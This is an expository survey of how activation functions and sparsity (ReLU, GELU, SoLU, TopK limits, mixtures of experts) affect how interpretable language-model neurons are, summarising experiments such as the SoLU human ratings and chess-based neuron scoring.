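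Networks can adapt to much higher sparsity if it is present during training. Li and colleagues trained an image transformer that kept only the 128 largest of 3,072 outputs in each layer, and it reached 74.83% accuracy, against 74.85% without the limit. Shvetsov and colleagues, however, report a sharp decline in performance above about 70% sparsity. That figure averages over several small architectures, and the curve they fitted is still nearly flat at 70%, where it implies a loss of about 0.2% of peak performance. The implied loss rises to 11% at 90% sparsity and 27% at 95%.

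A training penalty can increase sparsity further. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used ReLU gates and added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average size of the neurons' outputs. More than 99% of the outputs became zero, with a negligible effect on performance. However, the tokens that activated the most neurons often activated orders of magnitude more than the typical token. The researchers wanted to make models faster and cheaper to run, and they did not test whether the neurons that remained active were easier to understand.

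### Neurons that never fire

A layer can be sparse because different inputs activate different small groups of neurons, or because many neurons are dead, meaning they are never active. Only the first kind could help with interpretation, since dead neurons carry no information about the input.

Li and colleagues looked for dead neurons in a trained T5-Base model, using 409,600 tokens. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were active on less than 10% of tokens, but none was dead. The least active neuron fired on about four tokens (0.001%). The other layers looked similar.

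Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found a very different picture in a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons fired on an average token, and how many fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the activity of the neurons that the model actually uses:

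| Layer | Active per token | Active at least once in the batch | Active per token, among neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The first and last layers are about equally sparse by the usual measure, the share of neurons active per token. But nearly 87% of the neurons in the first layer never fired, and almost a third of the rest were active on a typical token. Nearly all the neurons in the last layer fired at some point, but each fired rarely. The 3% active per token still amounts to almost 1,000 neurons because the layer is so wide.

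A batch of 8,192 tokens is too small to prove that a neuron is dead, because it would usually miss a neuron that fires on 0.001% of tokens. Such a neuron might respond to something rare and specific, which is what interpretability researchers hope to find. Wild and Anderson therefore tested whether the silent neurons mattered. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they permanently switched off every neuron that had not fired in the current batch, about 30% of the total. This did not reduce accuracy over the rest of training, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse.

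Wild and Anderson found that the usual explanation for dead ReLU neurons does not fit their model well. In that explanation, one unusually large update during training pushes a neuron below zero for every input, and it then receives no gradient that could bring it back. GELU and SiLU neurons can recover more easily because these functions still have some slope below zero. In Wild and Anderson's model, few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did so soon afterwards. Some silent neurons also became active again, since changes in earlier layers can alter a neuron's inputs even when its own weights do not change. In the last layer, 12.2% of the neurons were silent in the first batch and active by the end.

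The number of dead neurons also depends on settings unrelated to the activation function. When Wild and Anderson lowered the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001, the share of first-layer neurons in use rose from 13.3% to 37.4%.

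## Human ratings: the softmax linear unit experiment

Counting active neurons does not show whether a person could name what each one responds to. The main blinded test of this is in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the Anthropic group that built the toy model of superposition. The group compared ordinary language models with models that used the softmax linear unit (SoLU), a new activation function it had designed to make neurons easier to read.

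### A function that makes neurons compete

ReLU, GELU and SiLU each act on one neuron at a time. With SoLU, a neuron's output also depends on the other neurons in its layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the layer's pre-activations. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, giving neuron i the share exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). The neuron's output is its pre-activation multiplied by its share. GELU instead multiplies each pre-activation xᵢ by approximately logistic(1.7xᵢ), and softmax extends the logistic function from two options to many. SoLU is therefore similar to GELU, except that increasing one neuron's share reduces the shares of the others.

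Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with layers of four neurons:

| Pre-activations | Shares | SoLU's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the large pre-activations are 4 times the small ones, and the function increases that ratio to about 80. The other two rows show why the function should favour one feature per neuron. A feature that activates a single neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons keeps a quarter.

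Comparing the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) is fairer, because both have Euclidean length 4. SoLU reduces the first to length 3.79 and the second to length 1, while ReLU leaves both unchanged. A network with SoLU can therefore transmit an important feature more strongly by giving it its own neuron than by spreading it across several.

### How the raters judged neurons

The researchers trained five pairs of models, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The largest had about 50 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same settings, except that one used SoLU followed by an extra normalisation step called LayerNorm. The researchers drew 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in total, and another 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

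Three of the researchers rated the neurons. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired strongly. Red shading showed how strongly it fired on each token. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music. The neurons appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one came from.

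The baseline almost certainly used GELU. Elhage and colleagues don't name its activation function, but they describe its architecture as similar to GPT-3's, which uses GELU, and they introduce SoLU as a modification of GELU. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) also reports training Anthropic's earlier language models much like GPT-3. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues call the comparison models GELU transformers in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

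### The ratings

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35% of baseline neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, they marked 20 of 60 baseline neurons (33%) and 25 of 60 SoLU neurons (42%) as interpretable.

With so few neurons per model, chance could account for some of these differences. The standard error of a proportion p among 60 neurons is √(p(1 − p)/60), or about 6 percentage points for both 35% and 60%. For the difference between two such proportions it is about 9 points, and a 95% margin of error is roughly twice that:

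| Models | Neurons of each kind | Baseline | SoLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size, up to 40 layers | 60 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 ± 17 points |
| All four sizes up to 40 layers | 240 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 ± 9 points |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 8 ± 17 points |

The advantage in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be due to chance in which neurons the researchers sampled, though the advantage at 64 layers could be. It is also uncertain whether SoLU helped less at 64 layers, since the difference between the two gains is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 19. These margins account only for the choice of neurons and not for differences between training runs, which can be large, as in the modular-addition networks. However, an unusual run is a less likely explanation because the result was similar at four model sizes.

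Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. But the baseline's share barely fell at that size, which counts somewhat against this explanation. They also consider the possibility that something about training very deep models might weaken SoLU's effect.

The control model scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU, so LayerNorm alone may account for a good part of the improvement. With only 60 neurons, however, the control's score is not statistically distinguishable from either model's.

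The raters applied different standards. One found about 20% of baseline neurons interpretable and the other two found about 40%, but all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. When the researchers compared notes afterwards, the stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. SoLU shrinks weak activations before raters see them, so a strict rater would have had less to object to in a SoLU neuron, even if the network still used those activations.

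The ratings are evidence that the activation function can affect how easily people can name what a neuron responds to. They also suggest that a function can improve on GELU in this way without ReLU's corner or exact zeros, since SoLU has no corner and outputs zero only when a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. The experiment compared two smooth functions and included no ReLU model, so it does not show whether ReLU would have done better than GELU or SoLU.

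### What the researchers found in SoLU models

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models informally. In the one-layer model they found a neuron that fired on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. They checked this interpretation against the neuron's output weights, which was possible because each neuron in a one-layer model adds directly to the scores of possible next tokens, apart from the effect of normalisation. The neuron raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. This is stronger evidence than a list of examples that activate the neuron, because it also shows how the neuron affects the output.

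In larger models, three early-layer neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none responded to it in English. A middle-layer neuron fired on numbers only when they counted people. A final-layer neuron fired on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers".

The researchers had made almost no progress with early layers in ordinary models, despite considerable effort. They did not search the baseline models again for comparison, so this is an experienced team's impression rather than a measurement.

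### The cost of SoLU and the repair

SoLU on its own made the models considerably worse. They generally performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. One would expect this if superposition is useful.

Adding LayerNorm after SoLU removed the performance penalty. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. With this step, each SoLU model performed like a baseline model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1%. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but showed no overall advantage or disadvantage.

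Models that perform equally well can still contain different information in their layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear connection. Feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GELU model hurt performance more than the reverse, at every layer they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent. Their models had only three or four layers, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

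### How LayerNorm cancels the competition

LayerNorm restores performance partly by undoing what SoLU does. Every share on a given token has the same denominator, S = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), so SoLU's output for neuron i is xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / S. Dividing a whole list by S also divides its average and its standard deviation by S, and LayerNorm then cancels the division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The later layers therefore receive exactly the same input as if each neuron applied x · exp(x) separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train a model with this simpler kind of function and switch to SoLU afterwards. The simpler function still amplifies large values relative to small ones, much more strongly than GELU or the exponential DNA filters do. It turns pre-activations of 1 and 3 into 2.7 and 60.3, a ratio of about 22.

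The raters, however, judged the activations before LayerNorm, where the division by S still has an effect. A neuron with a pre-activation of 4 outputs 3.79 if the other three neurons in its layer are at 0, but only 0.47 if one of them is at 6. The texts that activate a neuron most therefore tend to be ones where the other neurons in its layer have low pre-activations, and such texts may be easier to summarise with a single rule. This change in which examples the raters saw could explain part of the improvement. Elhage and colleagues did not ask raters to judge the same neurons without the division, so the size of the effect is unknown.

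LayerNorm also allows features to survive in activations that look negligible. Suppose one feature sets the first of four neurons to 4, and another feature sets the second and third neurons to 0.2:

| Features present | Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Second only | (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.05, 0.05, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
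| Both | (4, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | (3.76, 0.004, 0.004, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

LayerNorm scales the second feature's tiny activations up to full strength when that feature occurs alone, but leaves them almost undetectable when the first feature is also present. A rater who looked only at strong activations before LayerNorm would find the first feature and miss the second, even though later layers can use both.

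Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two such tiers of features, and looked for them by comparing examples before and after LayerNorm. One researcher studied a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among the weaker activations, examples that did not fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The researcher checked only this neuron in this way, and knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, but other neurons that the team inspected seemed to show the same pattern.

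SoLU may therefore make some features easier to read and others harder to find. The researchers still considered it an improvement because they could understand many more neurons than before. They also warned that someone who looked only at SoLU's outputs could wrongly believe they had understood everything in the layer.

### What strong examples leave out

The rating method has limits for any activation function, because a pattern in a neuron's strongest examples may depend on which texts researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT. In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels fitted neither description.

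Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across four datasets, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns. The "neurons" were dimensions of the final layer's output rather than MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. But the result shows that people can easily find a convincing pattern in a short list of strongly activating examples.

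The SoLU study required a pattern to explain 80% of the strongest firings, a stricter rule than the three sentences out of ten required by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Its raters still saw few counterexamples. If a neuron responded to only some phrases about music, a rater would have seen the phrases it ignored only if they appeared in the same snippets. Such errors should inflate the scores of both models, so they affect the percentages more than the comparison between them.

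Weaker activations are a more serious problem for the comparison, because SoLU treats them differently. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a single neuron's activation range, so the neuron's strongest examples may reveal only one of those concepts.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning at high activation would usually have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to make strong activations monosemantic, such as SoLU models. They now consider the metric a poor guide for choosing between architectures.

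### Why sparser neurons may still be polysemantic

Anthropic's researchers later tested much stronger forms of sparsity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

They explain the result with a model whose single neuron is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic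 neuron, even though directions cannot overlap in a model with one neuron.

This argument depends on the loss function that language models use, which penalises a low probability for the correct token. With squared error, which the toy models of superposition used, a neuron devoted to one feature can do as well as a neuron shared by several features, or better. Results from those toy models may therefore make monosemantic neurons look easier to obtain than they are in language models.

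The same reasoning applies to ReLU neurons. In a one-layer language model with 512 ReLU neurons, Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They concluded that changes to the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic, and instead used sparse autoencoders to look for features in combinations of neurons after training.

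Other researchers still try to build readability into the network, but they constrain more than the activation function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat SoLU's problem with LayerNorm as a reason to constrain the whole network. They describe transformers in which training sets most weights to zero, so that each neuron receives input from only a few others. These models have more monosemantic neurons, and researchers can trace a behaviour to a much smaller set of components. However, they take far more compute to train, and researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

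## Language models trained with different activations and scored automatically

The raters in the SoLU study saw only 60 neurons per model, and none of the models used ReLU. Automatic scoring can cover thousands of neurons, which lets researchers compare several activation functions in otherwise similar language models. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. ReLU scored lower than GELU in ordinary models, but clearly higher on one of two measures in a model made of many sub-networks.

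### Chess positions as an answer key

Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models, similar in design to GPT-2, to predict the next character in written records of chess games. The models receive only the moves, but the moves determine where every piece stands, so the researchers know which features to look for. There are 768 features, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as a white knight on f3. The test measures interpretability by how well single neurons match these features.

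The first score, coverage, depends on the best neuron for each feature. A neuron counts as firing if its output exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and the researchers pick the neuron and the fraction that give the highest F1. This standard measure combines precision, the share of the neuron's firings in which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences in which the neuron fires:

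F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 positions, and a white knight stands on f3 in 80 of them. If a white knight stands there in 200 positions in total, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. Coverage is the best F1 for each feature, averaged over all 768 features.

The second score, reconstruction, measures how much of the board one can recover from the neurons together. It uses only neurons with a precision of at least 0.95 for some feature, and predicts that feature whenever any of them fires. The neuron in the example would contribute nothing. But ten neurons that each fired on a different tenth of the knight's appearances, and never otherwise, would together recover the knight perfectly, even though each would have an F1 of only 0.18.

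Exact zeros alone don't raise either score. The cut-off for firing is never below zero, and above zero both GELU and ReLU rise steadily, so every cut-off on one function has an equivalent on the other. Replacing GELU with ReLU in a trained neuron would therefore not change its best possible F1 if its pre-activations stayed the same. Any difference in score between the models must come from what they learned in training.

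### GELU ahead of ReLU in ordinary models

The ordinary, or dense, models had 4,096 neurons per layer, and the researchers scored the sixth layer:

| Activation function | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |

The models have similar losses, so they predict moves about equally well. GELU scores highest on both measures, the opposite of what we would expect if ReLU's zeros made neurons match features better.

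SoLU also scored below GELU, although human raters had found more SoLU neurons interpretable. The raters could approve a neuron for any pattern they could name, whereas the chess scores are based only on pieces on squares.

The scoring may underrate GEGLU. A gated neuron can signal a feature with a large negative output, but the chess scores count only high positive outputs as firing. A GEGLU neuron that output −5 whenever a knight stood on f3, and about 0 otherwise, would score nothing for that feature. But single neurons were also less readable in Smithline and Mascioli's modular-addition networks when they used gated units, so GEGLU's low score may partly reflect neurons that are harder to interpret.

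### ReLU ahead of GELU in a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces an MLP layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Yang and colleagues used eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and ran two for each token, so each token used 4,096 of the layer's 16,384 neurons.

Their own design, MoE-X, makes two changes to a standard mixture. It uses ReLU in the experts, and its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates this from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running the expert. The researchers tested the two changes separately:

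| Activation function | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | favours sparse experts | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | favours sparse experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

With the standard router, ReLU raised reconstruction by 0.095 and left coverage about level. With the new router, it raised both.

With GELU, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons that ran had non-zero outputs. With ReLU, about 313 did under the standard router and about 166 under the new one. Switching to the new router nearly halved the number of neurons with non-zero outputs but raised each score by only about 0.01.

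Reconstruction can rise without coverage rising if a model gains neurons that are precise but narrow, like the ten knight neurons in the example. An investigator who sees one of these neurons fire can be almost certain that the feature is present, but the feature may also be present when the neuron doesn't fire.

### What could reconcile the two results

ReLU may help only when a layer has enough neurons to give many features a neuron of their own. Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense layer raised coverage. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a model with 2,048. The mixture has four times as many neurons as the dense models in the table, although only a quarter of its neurons run at once.

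A separate study in the same paper partly supports this explanation. The researchers made dense models sparser, either by replacing GELU with ReLU or by keeping only the largest activations in each layer. Coverage typically rose, and it rose more in larger models, though the sparsest settings were not always best. This seems to conflict with the table of dense models, where ReLU had lower coverage than GELU. The researchers discuss the two methods together, so keeping the largest activations may account for much of the improvement.

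Routing could also matter, because a neuron in a mixture can fire only when the router picks its expert. If the router sent most endgames to one expert, the neurons there would rarely fire in openings, which would make them more precise. But the GELU experts had a router too, so routing can explain ReLU's gain only if it helps ReLU experts more than GELU experts.

The models' starting points are a more serious problem for the comparison. Yang and colleagues did not train MoE-X from random weights but built it from a dense model that they had already trained:

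| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Starting from a trained model raised MoE-X's reconstruction score by 0.183, nearly twice the gain from ReLU. When trained from random weights, MoE-X scored lower than the standard GELU mixture on both measures. The paper does not specify whether the GELU mixture also started from a trained model. If it did not, it could have scored below the MoE-X that did because it had less training, not because GELU is a worse activation function. In dense models, longer training raised the reconstruction score by 0.066, more than twice the gap between the GELU and ReLU models.

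Finally, the paper reports only one score per model and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight GPT-2-size models with GELU that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. He scored how well each neuron's weights identified the inputs that activate it. The five models that trained properly scored between 33.6 and 38.4. The three that trained badly scored higher, between 40.7 and 49.2, so a score can rise because a model has learned less. Oskin's measure differs from coverage, but if coverage varied this much between runs, the chess gap of 0.044 between GELU and ReLU would be weak evidence for either function.

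### Descriptions written and scored by language models

Ordinary text, unlike a chessboard, provides no known set of correct features to compare neurons against, so researchers use language models to describe neurons and test the descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a test in which a model predicts a neuron's activations from its description. They used GPT-4 to apply this method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

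In its announcement of the study, OpenAI reported that training models with different activation functions "improved explanation scores", and the paper credits one researcher with suggesting a "sparse activation function". This is a hint that sparsity can help, but the announcement does not name the functions or give the size of the improvement, so it cannot be used to compare ReLU with GELU.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a simpler method, detection scoring. The scoring model reads a description of a neuron and several passages, then predicts which passages activate the neuron. Yang and colleagues applied this to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in MoE-X models trained on web text. For each neuron, they used 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, sampled evenly from the weakest activation to the strongest. The smaller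 MoE-X scored as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one scored higher. The MoE-X models differed from GPT-2 in width and routing as well as activation function, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of ReLU.

### ReLU with only eight active neurons

A more controlled experiment shows that making neurons easy to describe can take a great deal of sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer in their main model applies ReLU to 8,192 neurons, keeps the eight largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so at most 0.1% of the neurons are active on any token.

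The researchers sampled 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated a neuron most, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. Guessing would give a score of 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Plain ReLU, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
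| Plain ReLU, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The third model is the most informative control because it is as wide as the Sparse Transformer. The Sparse Transformer has many more neurons than the first two models, and extra width alone might let each neuron specialise. But with the third model's descriptions, only about 13 of 20 passages were sorted correctly, compared with 17 for the Sparse Transformer. Width probably helps a little, since the score rose by 0.10 from the narrowest ReLU model to the widest. The limit of eight neurons added another 0.20.

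ReLU's zeros alone therefore did not make these neurons easy to describe. A much stricter limit on the number of active neurons did, but the Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons as a plain ReLU model to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues also trained models with other widths and limits, and estimate from these that lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

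The experiment included no GELU or SiLU model, so it cannot show whether plain ReLU is better or worse than a smooth function. All the models shared one random seed, and the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of neurons. Even so, a gap of 0.20 between models of equal width is much larger than the differences in the chess table.

Compressing a layer into fewer neurons brought the mixed meanings back, which fits the superposition account. Korznikov and colleagues trained a layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate one layer of the Sparse Transformer. Each new neuron combined the roles of about 150 original ones. One, for example, combined the roles of a neuron for body parts and a neuron for expressions of time.

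The researchers also tested whether people could trace a prediction through the Sparse Transformer. For the story opening "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the next word, "eat", 95% of its normal probability. Across 16 prompts, the median was 12 neurons, and 15 of the prompts needed at most 49. The researchers did not trace the same predictions in the plain ReLU models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

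### How far to trust the description scores

A neuron can score highly even when its weaker responses don't fit the pattern of its strongest ones. One neuron in the Sparse Transformer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". It also fires, at about a tenth of that strength, on "that" in "One day she heard that", where nothing surprising follows. Korznikov and colleagues chose activating passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, so such weak responses had little effect on the score. The SoLU ratings also largely missed weak responses.

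Sparser neurons may also be easier to score regardless of their meaning. If a neuron fires on 5% of tokens, independently at each token, it fires at least once in 81% of 32-token passages. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens does so in only 3% of them. Passages where the denser neuron doesn't fire are unusual, and a short description may not capture what sets them apart. Some of the Sparse Transformer's advantage could come from this difference.

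*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the scoring procedure. It varied the texts, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but Korznikov and colleagues used the same procedure for all their models, so their ranking is more reliable than the individual values.

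In some test formats, it is possible to score highly without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored tests of features from sparse autoencoders, in which a language model judged whether the highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. A simple rule that ignored the description beat the displayed score in 735 of 1,001 tests and fell below it in 89. The Sparse Transformer study used judgements about whole passages instead, so this shortcut may not apply to it.

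### Forcing sparsity elsewhere in the model

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied a similar limit to the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, rather than to the neurons inside the MLP layers. In all but the last two layers, their models kept the 64 largest of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries and set the others to zero.

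To measure how selective an entry was, they averaged its activation for each token in the vocabulary, converted the averages into shares p that add up to 1, and computed the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. In 24-layer models, it was between 6 and 7 with the limit, compared with about 9.4 in the early layers of an ordinary model. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 9.4 corresponds to an even spread over about 12,000 of the 32,000 tokens, and 6.5 to about 670. A second measure, based on how similar in meaning an entry's preferred tokens were, also fell, from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7.

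These results show greater selectivity, but the comparison is biased towards the sparse models. The limit makes the hidden state sparse, but it also creates a privileged basis, and an ordinary hidden state has no activation function to do that. The entropy formula also requires non-negative averages, and those of an ordinary hidden state can be negative.

To test whether single entries affect the output, Takahashi and colleagues added a constant to them while the model generated text. Raising an entry linked to "work" produced text about power plants and engines. Raising one linked to numbers produced a nonsensical string of number words. The entries clearly influence the generated text, but they give only crude control over it.

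The limit also made the models worse. In the larger 24-layer model, perplexity on held-out text rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing, though the researchers describe the model's accuracy on tests other than perplexity as competitive.

Temporarily limiting how many units are active during training may be enough to change what neurons learn. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict text both normally and with all but a few units in each layer switched off. They removed the switches after training and left the activation function unchanged throughout. Neurons in the finished model had better automatic explanations than those in an ordinary model, but the researchers report that overall sparsity decreased. They measured sparsity by the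 total size of the activations, which can rise because the same neurons fire more strongly, so the result does not establish that more neurons were active. It does suggest that specialisation during training can matter more for interpretability than how many activations are zero afterwards.

### Reading a neuron's inputs from its weights

Oskin studied whether a neuron's weights are enough to predict which tokens activate it most, without running the model on a large collection of text. In addition to the GELU models, he trained models that differed only in their MLP neurons, including versions with ReLU, softplus and sigmoid.

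With GELU, the weights predicted the eight strongest inputs far better than chance, but the predictions became worse than chance further down the list. With softplus and sigmoid, the predictions stayed about as accurate as the method allows throughout the list. ReLU also made neurons easier to interpret than GELU did, but with some loss of accuracy.

The dip in GELU helps to explain this. A neuron's weights determine its pre-activation, so they can rank inputs by pre-activation, but the ranking by output may differ:

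| Pre-activation | GELU | ReLU | Softplus, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.39 |
| −3 | −0.004 | 0 | 0.05 |

GELU reverses the order of these two inputs, ReLU makes them equal, and softplus preserves the order. On this measure, a model with a smooth function that never outputs zero can therefore be easier to interpret than one with ReLU. Some of the models had an extra training term that sharpened their neurons' outputs. Oskin trained a sigmoid model without that term to separate the term's effect from the activation function's.

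Neurons that never output zero are harder to edit. Oskin added new associations to models by rewriting the weights of a single spare neuron. With softplus or sigmoid, the rewritten neuron affected the output on every input, so he needed a second change to confine the effect to the intended inputs.

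## Neurons in existing language models with smooth activations

Researchers built the chess models and the Sparse Transformer for experiments, so they could choose the activation function. Anyone who wants to explain Llama, Qwen or Gemma has to work with the smooth function its developers chose. Studies of these models usually have no matching ReLU model, so they cannot show whether ReLU would have made the neurons clearer. They can still test whether researchers miss something when they study smooth neurons the way they study ReLU neurons, and whether single neurons are still useful for explaining what a model does.

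### Negative pre-activations and grammar

Many researchers treat a neuron with a negative pre-activation as off. This is correct for ReLU, but they also do it for GELU and SiLU. Gerstner and Schütze quote Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2023 described GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". Gurnee and colleagues also hoped to see case studies in which GELU's negative values mattered.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied a small group of unusual neurons. They ran each model on Wikipedia text and rescaled every neuron's pre-activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between these values and a Gaussian, the average distance the values would have to move to match it. The neurons with the largest distances tend to have very different pre-activations for nearly identical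 inputs.

In each layer, the researchers took about the top 1% of these neurons and replaced the pre-activation a with max(a, 0) before applying the activation function. Positive values pass through GELU or SiLU as usual, so this clamp removes only the small values that the function outputs for negative pre-activations.

Removing these small values by clamping 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled that of Qwen3 8B. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had much less effect.

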